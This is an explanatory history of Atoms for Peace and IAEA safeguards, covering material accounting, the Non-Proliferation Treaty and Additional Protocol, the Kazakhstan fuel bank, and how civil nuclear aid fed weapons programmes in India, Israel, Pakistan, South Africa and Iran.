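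Congress preferred direct deals because they let the United States choose the recipients, whereas an international agency might have sent American uranium to Soviet allies. Buyers found direct deals quicker than going through the agency, and no more expensive. The agency had no general safeguards rules until 1961, and its Board was so divided by the Cold War that it held 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first safeguards staff. In 1958 the United States accepted Euratom's own inspections as a substitute for the agency's, which shut the agency out of the region where nuclear power seemed most likely to grow. Sterling Cole, a former American congressman and the agency's first director general, opposed that decision and criticised Washington for undercutting the agency with bilateral aid.

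Even without these obstacles, the stockpile would probably have failed for lack of customers. Fischer's 1987 article *Looking back* points out that by 1957 there was a glut of nuclear material. Nuclear power started slowly, so even direct American exports stayed small. The agency turned instead to work that needed little or no fuel, such as fellowships, safety standards and the use of radioisotopes in medicine and farming.

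### The 1960s and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The agency became more important when the United States and the Soviet Union began to agree on safeguards, in about 1963. The Soviet Union had often sided with India against strong safeguards, and it exported reactors without inspection, although it required recipients to return the used fuel. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two governments looked for arms control measures they could agree on. France had tested a bomb in 1960, and China followed in 1964. With the Soviet and American positions on safeguards closer, the Board could extend the 1961 rules, which had covered only fairly small reactors, into a complete system.

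The United States could now hand over its own inspections to the agency. Most of its bilateral agreements had provided for this to happen eventually, and during the 1960s suppliers and recipients began asking the agency to take over. The agency, which had failed as a supplier, was becoming the inspector of material that other governments supplied.

These safeguards still covered only particular plants and shipments, so a country could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and build another that was not inspected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970, closed this gap for the countries that joined it. They promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, known as full-scope safeguards. The clause that Thailand had proposed in 1956 became a legal basis for these inspections.

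The treaty made an exception for countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They could keep their weapons if they joined, but they had to promise not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In return for the other members forgoing nuclear weapons, Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

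The Non-Proliferation Treaty wrote the exchange behind Atoms for Peace into international law, but it changed what each side promised. Bilateral agreements had required a recipient to make promises about particular goods, whereas the treaty required promises about its whole nuclear programme before it had received anything. The suppliers' promises became vaguer, because Article IV does not oblige any country to sell a particular reactor to a particular buyer. The treaty also does not prohibit enrichment or reprocessing, so a member can, without breaking the rules, build an enrichment plant under inspection and come much closer to being able to make a bomb. India objected to the treaty's division between countries with and without nuclear weapons, much as it had objected to unequal inspection in 1956, and never joined.

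### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

A government that fears losing its foreign fuel supply has a legitimate reason to build its own enrichment plant. An international fuel bank is meant to weaken that reason by holding a stock of nuclear fuel for countries that meet its conditions. The agency now owns one at Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. Cutler (2026), in *Kazakhstan Recasts Its Nuclear Past*, describes the bank's purpose as supporting access to fuel without encouraging more enrichment programmes.

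Voluntary contributions of about $150 million funded the agency's fuel bank in Kazakhstan. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, offered $50 million with the backing of the investor Warren Buffett, on condition that governments raise another $100 million. The United States gave about half of the governments' share, and the European Union, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Kazakhstan provided the rest. Kazakhstan's government and the agency approved the hosting agreement in 2015, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan and IAEA sign agreement to set up LEU fuel bank* (2015). The uranium arrived in October and December 2019.

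The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride. The IAEA says this is enough for one full load of fuel for a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor, or for three of the partial reloads that keep such a reactor running. If the uranium is enriched to between 3 and 5%, like most reactor fuel, it contains at most 4.5 tonnes of uranium-235, less than Eisenhower pledged in 1956. The stock would be a significant help to a country with one or two reactors but of little use to one with dozens.

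A country can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot get fuel on the market or by any other means. According to the IAEA, it must also have a full-scope safeguards agreement in force, and the Board must not be considering any problem with how the country is carrying out its safeguards. These conditions exclude some of the governments with the most reason to fear a cut-off. Neither India, which has never accepted full-scope safeguards, nor a country in a dispute over its compliance would qualify. An eligible buyer would still need a company to turn the uranium into fuel that fits its reactor, and that company might be the supplier that had cut it off.

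No country appears to have used the bank. The plant that stores the uranium has said that nobody had requested any since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. In September 2026 a Kazakh official cited the bank at the agency's General Conference as a contribution to fuel security, but Kemelova's report of the speech, *Kazakhstan Highlights New Stage of Nuclear Development at IAEA Conference* (2026), mentions no sale. Kazakhstan was also discussed that June as a possible custodian for Iran's enriched uranium, according to RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center*, but that would be a separate arrangement. A reserve of last resort can be useful even if nobody draws on it, so a better test is whether the bank has persuaded any government to give up plans for enrichment, and it is hard to name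 one.

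## How safeguards check a promise of peaceful use

Safeguards work much like a financial audit. A government tells the International Atomic Energy Agency what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check whether the material is still there.

### From declaration to conclusion

Before any material arrives, the government sends the agency the plant's design, including its layout and the points where the operator will measure material. Inspectors visit to confirm that the building matches the drawings, because an undeclared pipe or exit could be used to remove material.

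The operator then keeps two kinds of records. Accounting records list every batch that enters or leaves. Operating records cover such things as a reactor's power output, which inspectors can use to calculate how much plutonium should have formed in the fuel. At the end of each accounting period, typically a year, the operator takes stock of everything in the plant. Inspectors compare the records with the reports the government sent to Vienna, count and weigh items, measure their radiation, and take samples for laboratory analysis.

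The central calculation is the material balance:

**material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock**

The part in brackets is the amount that should be in the plant according to the books, and the closing stock is the amount the operator finds. Suppose a plant opens the year with 100 kilograms, receives 50 and ships 40. The book amount is 110 kilograms, so if the operator finds 109, 1 kilogram is unaccounted for.

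Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal on a container shows inspectors whether someone has opened it, though it doesn't prevent anyone from doing so. Cameras record movements in places such as the pools where used fuel cools. Agency staff combine all this with satellite images and other information, and the agency reports its conclusions to the Board of Governors once a year.

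The IAEA lists ways a government might try to cheat. An operator could falsify records, replace real fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another plant for the duration of an inspection. It could also hide a theft within normal measurement error, which is the hardest method to detect at a large plant.

### Significant quantities and time limits

Inspectors can't account for every gram, so the agency plans its work around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a country would have to enrich the material further before using it in a bomb. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing, but they aren't especially cautious, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only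 about 6 kilograms of plutonium and later designs could use less.

The agency also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, assuming that it had already built the workshops and tested the other components:

- 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal;
- 1 to 3 weeks for pure compounds of either;
- 1 to 3 months for either material in used fuel;
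- 3 to 12 months for uranium below 20%.

The agency uses these estimates to guide how soon it aims to detect a loss. Its goal is one month for a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium (IAEA 2025), and usually three months for material in used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. A well-prepared country that already had the metal could shape it into bomb parts in about a week, so inspectors might discover the loss only after the parts were finished.

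### A research reactor

A hypothetical research reactor has 25 fuel elements, each containing 160 grams of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to about 20%, for a total of 4 kilograms of uranium-235. During the year the operator receives 5 new elements and ships out 4 used ones, so there should be 26 at the end. An inspector can count them and check their serial numbers. If there are only 25, one is missing, and measurement error can't explain it. For material in countable items like these, the agency expects the difference between the records and the count to be exactly zero.

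An inspector would still need to check that none of the 26 is a dummy, for example by measuring the radiation from a sample of them. But the stakes are low, because if the fuel is enriched to just under 20%, a government would need all the fuel from 19 such reactors to reach a significant quantity. At exactly 20%, the fuel counts as highly enriched and the fuel from 7 reactors would be enough, although the material is practically the same. Fuel makers therefore usually aim for slightly below 20%.

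The operator could also misuse the reactor without touching the declared fuel, by putting undeclared natural uranium near the core and later removing it to extract the plutonium. The reactor's power limits how much plutonium this can produce. Even reactors suited to making plutonium produce only about a gram a day for each megawatt of heat, so a 1-megawatt reactor running all year would need more than 20 years to make 8 kilograms.

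Four full cores of highly enriched fuel at the American export limit of 1958, 8 kilograms of uranium-235 each, would contain more than a significant quantity, and the uranium would need no further enrichment. Counting the fuel would still reveal a theft, but the country would need much less time to use the stolen uranium than it would with low-enriched fuel.

### A plutonium plant

Once a reprocessing plant has dissolved used fuel, there are few separate items left to count. The plutonium is in liquids and powders, and some of it sticks to pipes or goes out with the waste. The operator has to estimate the quantities from measurements of volumes, weights and samples, all of which contain errors.

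According to Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002), the Rokkasho plant in northern Japan could produce as much as 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. That is a design figure, and the campaign group WISE counts 19 delays to the plant's opening by 2013. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% in the material balance of a plant of this kind, a value it set in the 1970s from operating experience. At Rokkasho's design output, that is about 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities.

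The 1% is a standard deviation, so errors larger than 80 kilograms would be fairly common. If the errors follow the usual bell curve and inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of 20, they can raise the alarm only when more than about 130 kilograms seem to be missing. If the operator takes 8 kilograms, enough for a bomb, the chance of an alarm rises from 5% to about 6%. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of noticing only if the operator took about 260 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities.

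One remedy is to take stock more often. Each month's share of 8,000 kilograms is about 670, and 1% of that is less than 7 kilograms. Instruments in the tanks can provide frequent estimates without shutting the plant down. Frequent checks make a sudden large theft much easier to notice. They help less against a slow one, because the monthly errors add up. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total for the year is about 23 kilograms. But if one instrument always reads 1% too high, the error for the year is again 80 kilograms.

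The other remedy is surveillance. According to CNIC's *Data*, a commentary by a Japanese anti-nuclear group, Japan's government points out that seals and cameras supplement the material balances. The group answers that the balances remain the core of the system. Both points are fair. Diverted plutonium has to leave the building, so cameras and radiation monitors at the exits may well detect 8 kilograms that the balance would miss. But they cover only the routes the agency thought of, whereas an accurate enough balance would show a loss by any route.

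Discrepancies do occur without any sign of theft. According to WISE, a gap of about 200 kilograms, or 25 significant quantities, emerged in 2003 in the accounts for 6.9 tonnes of plutonium separated at Japan's smaller Tokai plant. Nobody has shown that anyone took the material, but accounts with a gap that large could not have ruled out theft.

The agency can therefore give strong assurance about a small research reactor and much weaker assurance about a large reprocessing plant. This difference supports the American decision in 1955 to ask for used fuel back.

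### Three generations of rules

This accounting covers only material the agency has a right to inspect, and governments have extended that right in two large steps.

The agency's first safeguards agreement, in January 1959, covered a small Japanese reactor and its fuel. The general rules that followed in 1961 applied to particular items, such as a reactor, a shipment of fuel or a quantity of heavy water. According to Fischer (2007), the Board conceded a lot to get the rules accepted. Inspectors had to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit. The government could choose which airport and roads they used and have officials accompany them everywhere.

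Safeguards of this kind, called item-specific safeguards, still apply in India, Israel and Pakistan. The agency concluded that the safeguarded items in these countries remained in peaceful use in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That conclusion can be correct even though all three countries have nuclear weapons, because they made the weapons with other material. Even these rules did not cover some early exports, such as India's Cirus reactor.

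In 1971 the Board approved the detailed rules for the full-scope safeguards that the Non-Proliferation Treaty required. West Germany and Japan, whose membership the treaty needed, worried about industrial espionage and competitors in the nuclear-weapon states, which did not have to accept inspection. They won two limits on inspectors, who would normally visit only plants the government had declared and, within those plants, could go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance.

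These limits allowed Iraq to hide a large weapons programme from inspectors. Iraq had ratified the treaty in 1969 and accepted inspection of its declared reactors and fuel. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered the programme, which included plants to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, where inspectors had been visiting the declared reactors. The material they checked was where it should have been, and they had no routine right to look in the other buildings.

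More accurate measurement would not have exposed Iraq's undeclared programme, because safeguards did not cover it. Iraq also planned to misuse declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, but bombing stopped the work in January 1991. Inspectors would probably have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit, but that might have been too late, because Iraq was counting on having a weapon by then or soon after.

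The agency responded by trying to check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. From 1992 it asked governments to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. The earlier deadline had been 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Some changes needed new legal powers, so in May 1997 the Board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must report on uranium mines, on nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, and on the manufacture and export of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit other buildings on a nuclear site, often at a day's notice or less, and can take dust samples that may reveal traces of enriched uranium or plutonium.

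| Rules | What they cover | What inspectors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-specific, from 1961 | Listed plants, material and equipment | Removal or misuse of the listed items | Everything else in the country |
| Full-scope, from 1971 | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Loss of declared material and misuse of declared plants | Plants that the government never declared |
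| Additional Protocol, from 1997 | Wider information and access, on top of full-scope safeguards | Signs of undeclared plants and material | Well-hidden sites, and weapons work that leaves no nuclear traces |

Even the Additional Protocol does not let inspectors go anywhere at any time, and a country can decline to sign it. The protocol also leaves open a gap in full-scope safeguards. A country may withdraw material from inspection for a military use the treaty does not ban, such as submarine fuel, if it makes an arrangement with the agency and promises not to use the material in weapons.

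Evidence of hidden work can also take a long time to emerge. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2025) set out the case that three undeclared sites had been part of an organised Iranian nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The agency had found traces of nuclear material that Iran had not credibly explained. The report came about 20 years after the programme ended.

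### Coverage and money

By the end of June 2025, 191 countries had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Of these, 144 also had an Additional Protocol. Another 13, with little or no declared nuclear material, still had an old form of agreement that suspends most inspection rights, and the agency no longer draws any conclusion about them.

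The agency's strongest finding, which it calls the "broader conclusion", is that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. A country can get it only with both full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force. In its statement on the 2025 results, the EU (2026) counted 75 countries with this conclusion and 63 still being evaluated. For most countries, then, the agency cannot yet say that it has looked for undeclared material and found no sign of any.

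IAEA inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency also collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images.

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, or 39% of the regular operating budget. That is an average of less than €1 million for each country with a safeguards agreement. Member states refused even an increase for inflation, although the agency says it is safeguarding a record amount of nuclear material. Many also pay late. The EU put unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed to the regular budget for 2025.

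### After inspectors find a problem

The agency hopes to prevent diversion by making it likely that a cheating government will be caught early, since inspectors can't lock up a government's plutonium or arrest anyone. It concedes that nobody can measure how well this deterrent works. Once its Board reports a violation to the UN Security Council, any response depends on governments. North Korea was the second country, after Iraq, that the agency found violating full-scope safeguards. In 1992, inspectors noticed that North Korea's plutonium declarations did not match their samples. The country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

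The current case is Iran, whose enrichment plants Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. In February 2026, according to the IAEA (2026), Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". By June 2026 the agency had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year, its director general told the Board. If all of it was enriched to 60%, the highest level Iran is known to have produced in quantity, it contained more than ten significant quantities.

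Iran has also never let the agency inspect an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants, but it also ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a Board meeting on 19 November. By then the uranium had gone uninspected for 17 months, although the agency aims to detect a loss of this kind of material within one month.

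### What inspectors cannot take back

Inspectors can count fuel, but they can do nothing about what a recipient's scientists have learned. The agency still applies no safeguards to most of the fellowships and scientific visits it pays for. Its staff take a case to the Board only if they think the help would contribute substantially to a project in a sensitive field. A chemist who has learned abroad how to separate plutonium can go home and use the method in a plant that no inspector has the right to enter.

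A country's technical knowledge affects how the agency plans its inspections. For each country with full-scope safeguards, staff map the plausible routes to one significant quantity and estimate how long each would take, given the country's industry and technical skills. They class a route of two years or less as near-term and one of five years or more as long-term. They check shorter routes more often and more intensively, especially routes that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium or the plants that make them. Training that shortens a country's route to a bomb can therefore lead to more inspections, for as long as the country accepts them.

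## How civil nuclear help reached weapons programmes

No country is known to have made a bomb from fuel that the United States supplied under inspection. Civil help reached weapons programmes by less direct routes, some of which a supplier can control much better than others.

Material such as uranium or heavy water is the easiest to control, because a supplier can refuse to send more. Equipment is harder to control, because a reactor stays where it is after relations go bad and its owner may find fuel elsewhere. The supplier has no control over trained people or published knowledge.

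But published knowledge is rarely enough. The United States and France declassified detailed information about reprocessing in the 1950s. Cirincione and Wolfsthal (2004), in *A Plutonium Primer*, point out that the engineering is still difficult, and that almost every country that has tried to build a plutonium bomb has looked for help from advanced nuclear suppliers. India got help by all four routes.

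### India's start

India's nuclear programme began before Eisenhower's offer. Homi Bhabha chaired an atomic energy committee from 1945, two years before independence, and geologists found the country's first uranium deposit in 1951, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *The Tricolours of Nuclear India*.

Also in 1951, India and France agreed to study a new type of reactor together. Sarkar's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* describes this as the first such agreement outside the United States, Britain and Canada, the three countries that had worked on the wartime bomb. Both India and France resented American secrecy. India gave France priority access to its beryllium, a metal that slows neutrons, and the two countries shared their findings. The agreement gave India a willing partner two years before Eisenhower's speech, and Indian scientists trained in French laboratories.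 The joint design did not become the reactor that made India's plutonium.

Britain then provided drawings and enriched fuel for Apsara, a small research reactor that Indian engineers built at Trombay, near Bombay, and started in August 1956.

### The reactor and the heavy water

India's plutonium came from CIRUS, a larger reactor at the same site. India and Canada began talks on the reactor in late 1954 and reached an agreement in April 1956 (Sarkar, 2022, *Ploughshares and Swords*). Canada paid about half the cost through the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme, and hoped to gain a foothold in the Indian market. The 40-megawatt reactor ran on natural uranium and heavy water. Its name combines "Canada-India Reactor" with "US" for the United States, which supplied the heavy water.

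The US Atomic Energy Commission agreed to sell India 10 tons of heavy water in February 1955, more than a year before the Canadian agreement. American officials were eager to please India because they feared the Soviet Union and China would draw it closer to their side, according to Lavoy's Arms Control Association article. The commission later approved another 11 tons at $28 a pound, according to its minutes. At that price, all 21 tons would have cost just under $1.2 million.

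Strauss had the commission sell the heavy water without the usual bilateral agreement, which would have ruled out every military use. India promised only to use the heavy water for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". Canada's clause also covered "any products resulting from" the reactor's use, including the plutonium. But neither set of terms let the supplier check what India did with the plutonium, and neither expressly ruled out a "peaceful" nuclear explosion, as Cline (1972) told the director of central intelligence in *Possibility of an Indian Nuclear Test*.

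In September 1955 Isidor Rabi warned Gerard Smith, the State Department's adviser on nuclear affairs, that without effective international controls "even a country like India" would "go into the weapons business" once it was producing some plutonium. Rabi was a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee. The commission had already agreed to the first sale of heavy water to India, but the United States still had time to ask for inspections because India did not make its formal promise about the material until 1956.

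Officials seem to have thought they could manage the problem under the right conditions, which the heavy-water sale did not create. *Control of Peacetime Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955) records an October 1955 conversation in which the secretary of state mentioned Bernard Baruch's worry that the control of peaceful atomic energy was no longer being considered. The official who recorded the conversation replied that, after technical talks with the Soviets in Geneva, he and his colleagues still believed they could control power reactors "in the right circumstances".

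India then reduced its dependence further by making its own fuel. According to Denney's *Possible Indian Nuclear Weapons Development*, by February 1964 domestic uranium had replaced the Canadian fuel in CIRUS, and the reactor was no longer under safeguards. The heavy water did not restrict India either, because the United States had sold it "outright without controls".

### From published chemistry to a plutonium plant

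India still had to separate the plutonium from the used fuel, which required engineering designs as well as the published chemistry. In 1959 Bhabha bought the designs from Vitro International, an American company. Vitro's parent company had designed a reprocessing plant at Hanford, the site in Washington state where the US government made plutonium for bombs. According to Sarkar's book, the sale was legal and caused no controversy at the time.

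Indian engineers adapted American designs and built the plant themselves. Bhabha credited the plant entirely to Indian scientists and engineers, leaving out the American designs. Because India had built the plant, no foreign supplier had a right to inspect it.

Part of India's nuclear workforce trained abroad. About 1,100 Indians are commonly said to have trained at American nuclear facilities between 1955 and 1974, and others went to Canada's laboratory at Chalk River. It is hard to link a particular course to any part of the bomb, but the training gave India a large nuclear workforce years before it could have trained one alone. The Americans also gave Bhabha eight volumes of reactor data at the 1955 Geneva conference, as the newspaper report *Industrial Use of Atom* describes, though these probably mattered less because India was about to get a whole reactor.

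The plant began operating in 1964, and American analysts could not find a civil need for it. That May, Hughes wrote in *Indian Nuclear Weapons Development* that India would have no power reactor burning plutonium for years and could cheaply buy the small amounts it needed for research. He also noted a report that operators were changing the fuel in CIRUS every six months, which was unusually often for a research reactor but suited to producing weapons-grade plutonium. He had no direct evidence of a weapons programme, but he thought India had probably already made the first deliberate decision towards one, which was to have uninspected plutonium available on demand.

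The Indian diplomat R. K. Nehru likewise told the Australian envoy that the process had some industrial uses, but mattered mainly because India could use it for military purposes if necessary (Plimsoll, in *Savingram from Plimsoll to Department of External Affairs*). India also had a long-term civil plan. It has little uranium and a lot of thorium, and it wanted plutonium to start a new generation of reactors. That plan explains why India wanted a reprocessing plant eventually, but not why it needed one in 1964.

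### The "peaceful" explosion

The idea of a peaceful nuclear explosion came from the superpowers. Under Project Plowshare, American weapons scientists had proposed using nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours, and later to release natural gas. Bhabha used the idea after China tested a bomb in October 1964. Citing American figures, he said India could set off a two-megaton explosion for $600,000. A few months later he told an American visitor that one crude device would cost about $10 million.

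In November 1964 Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri told parliament that Bhabha had persuaded him that nuclear devices were useful for work such as digging tunnels. Abraham and Ramana, who have written books on India's nuclear programme, treat this as the approval that eventually led to the 1974 test.

Foreign governments soon saw the loophole. In October 1965 the CIA predicted that India might call a nuclear test peaceful research and claim it had kept its promise to Canada. Canadian inspectors who visited CIRUS in June 1968 were disturbed by data suggesting that India was working towards a nuclear device, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*. In November 1970 the United States formally told India that using plutonium from CIRUS in any explosive, whatever its purpose, would break the heavy-water agreement, but India disagreed.

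Officials who saw the loophole still could not predict when India would use it. In early 1972 Cline estimated that India had separated 50 to 60 kilograms of plutonium, six or seven times the amount the IAEA assumes a country needs for one bomb. He thought India might have built a device already but would probably not test it for some time. That March the head of Canada's nuclear regulator, just back from India, told American diplomats there was "no chance" of a test while Prime Minister Indira Gandhi and Homi Sethna, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, were in office (US Embassy Canada's *India’s Nuclear Intentions* (1972)). His agency judged the same year that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and write it off as scrap or processing losses.

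India set off its device on 18 May 1974, about 100 metres under the desert at Pokhran in Rajasthan, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. India put the yield at 12 kilotons, though other estimates go as low as 8. On the day of the test, the senior American diplomat in New Delhi wrote that if the plutonium came from CIRUS, "we have a problem" with the Indian government (Schneider 1974, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*).

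India's ambassador in Washington said that his country had used only its own technology, material and people, and had broken no agreement. The first claim was false, because India had used a Canadian reactor, American heavy water and American plant designs. The second is harder to dismiss, because the promises from 1956 did not mention explosions, and one party cannot add a condition 14 years later by announcing how it reads the text. The United States had itself set off a nuclear explosion to release natural gas one year and one day before India's test.

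But an Indian ambassador had already conceded that the technology for peaceful and military explosions was the same, so India would learn how to make a bomb from a peaceful one too. India never used nuclear explosions for mining or oil, and when it tested again in 1998, it openly called the devices weapons. India probably kept the letter of two badly written promises, but it defeated their purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had closed this loophole for its members in 1970 by banning "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, but India had not joined.

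### How much later India would have had a bomb

The heavy water was the most direct American contribution, and India could have replaced it. In 1962 India opened its own heavy-water plant at Nangal, built with West German help. The plant could make about 14 tonnes a year, so it could have matched the American sale in roughly a year and a half at full output. Norway also exported heavy water. CIRUS started in 1960 and reached full power only in late 1963. If it had started in 1964 instead and taken as long to reach full power, India would have had plutonium in quantity about four years later than it did.

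The reactor would have been harder to replace. A secret 1943 agreement barred the United States, Britain and Canada from sharing atomic information with other countries unless all three consented, so Canada could hardly have exported CIRUS if Washington had insisted on secrecy. The most likely alternative supplier was France, which was already India's partner and later offered it power reactors without safeguards. Without France, India would have had to build a reactor of this size itself, which could have taken much longer. Dhruva, the larger successor to CIRUS that India built itself, took about a decade and did not start operating until 1985. France had released the chemistry of reprocessing too, and French companies later sold complete reprocessing plants, so American secrecy would have slowed India but not stopped it.

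Without Atoms for Peace, India would, at a rough guess, have had enough plutonium for a bomb three to eight years later than it did, depending mostly on France. The test might have been delayed by less. In 1964 Denney thought India could have a crude device within one to three years of opening the plant, but India took ten. Politics delayed the programme longer than any shortage of equipment did. A delay in getting plutonium could still have mattered in 1968, when India turned down the Non-Proliferation Treaty and already had an uninspected supply.

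The size of American nuclear aid is a poor guide to how much it helped weapons programmes. Lavoy counts more than $93 million in American loans and grants for Indian nuclear projects between 1954 and 1974. Three-quarters went to the Tarapur power station, which the United States inspected and which contributed nothing to India's 1974 bomb. The heavy water, which did contribute, cost little more than 1% as much.

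### Israel and Pakistan

Israel's bomb depended mainly on French help. The American programme gave Israel training and a 5-megawatt research reactor at Soreq, which started in 1960 and ran on highly enriched fuel under inspection. In 1957 France agreed to supply a reactor much better suited to making a bomb, which Israel built at Dimona, and French companies also helped with an underground reprocessing plant. Norway sold Israel the heavy water. Israel probably had its first weapons by 1967.

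Lavoy lists Israel among the countries that diverted American help to military use. That is fair if help includes training people and giving them practice at running a reactor, but no public evidence shows that Israel made bomb material at Soreq. Some American officials suspected Israel of getting highly enriched uranium from a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, in the 1960s. Nobody has proved this, and it would have been theft from a plant inside the United States, not misuse of an export. Without Atoms for Peace, Israel might have lost a year or so while the French trained more of its staff.

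Pakistan's nuclear programme depended more on the American offer at the start. According to Lavoy, Pakistan had no nuclear programme before the United States awakened its interest. The Americans trained Pakistani scientists and helped pay for a 5-megawatt research reactor near Islamabad, which started in 1965. This gave Pakistan an experienced atomic energy commission and staff, some of whom later worked on the bomb.

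Pakistan got the material for its bomb by another route. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch company in the early 1970s, took designs for enrichment centrifuges and the names of the firms that supplied the parts. Pakistan then bought the parts, mostly in Europe, and China is widely reported to have given it a bomb design. Pakistan also ordered a reprocessing plant from France, which quietly dropped the contract in 1978. By March 1979 the US secretary of state had written to President Carter about Pakistan's secret explosives programme, according to NonPro Archive's *Carter Admin Told Pakistan It Knew About Its Enrichment Program; Discussed Weapons* (1979).

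Without American help, Pakistan would still have had Khan's designs, and its programme would probably have been delayed by a year or two. The help that reached India may have had a larger effect, because it gave Pakistan a stronger reason to build a bomb. In the mid-1960s Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then foreign minister, said that Pakistanis would eat grass if necessary to match an Indian bomb. As leader, he began the weapons effort in 1972, after Pakistan lost a war to India, and the Indian test two years later made it more urgent.

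### South Africa and Iran

South Africa is the clearest example of how much training people can matter. The United States supplied SAFARI-1, a 20-megawatt research reactor that started up in 1965, and its highly enriched fuel. It also trained many of the country's nuclear scientists. In the 1970s the head of South Africa's Atomic Energy Board publicly credited American training with much of the country's nuclear progress.

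South Africa built six nuclear weapons, which it dismantled around 1990. It enriched the uranium for them with its own process, possibly developed with some West German help, and did not use the American reactor or its fuel. Its uranium industry had begun before Atoms for Peace, supplying the American and British weapons programmes. If the United States had not trained South Africa's scientists, Britain and West Germany could have done so, though perhaps not as many or as quickly. Without the American training, a delay of two to five years in the weapons programme seems plausible, but there is little evidence for any particular figure.

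Iran has never tested a nuclear weapon. The United States supplied a 5-megawatt research reactor in Tehran, which started up in 1967 on highly enriched fuel, and American universities trained Iranian engineers in the 1970s. One of them, Ali Akbar Salehi, earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later ran Iran's atomic energy organisation. American supply ended after the 1979 revolution. Iran got its first centrifuge designs from Khan's network in the late 1980s. China and Russia helped with civil plants.

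Iran used its old American reactor for small undeclared experiments in making and separating plutonium, which it later admitted to the IAEA. In 2010 it also gave the reactor's need for fuel as its reason for enriching uranium to nearly 20%, a level that takes most of the enrichment work needed to reach bomb grade. The reactor probably saved Iran little time, because Iran could have invented another reason to enrich and its centrifuges did not depend on American help. In November 2026 inspectors still could not account for the highly enriched uranium that Iran had before the bombing of June 2025.

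### Weiss and Lavoy

Leonard Weiss, a former US Senate aide who helped write the 1978 US law on nuclear exports, argued in a 2003 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Atoms for Peace had accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons. He considered the question long settled. He also argued that the programme helped some countries build more advanced arsenals than they would otherwise have had, which could be true even of a country that would have built a bomb anyway.

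Lavoy replied that this was "correct but somewhat incomplete". He agreed that the programme sped up the spread of nuclear technology and that American officials failed to enforce their own rules. But he argued that it also created the IAEA, the practice of safeguards and the expectation that most countries would not build nuclear weapons. By his account, these tools detected and stopped military programmes in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. The IAEA Bulletin (2003), whose publisher has an obvious interest in the conclusion, similarly argued that secrecy would not have stopped the spread of nuclear knowledge and that the system of rules would probably not have existed without the programme.

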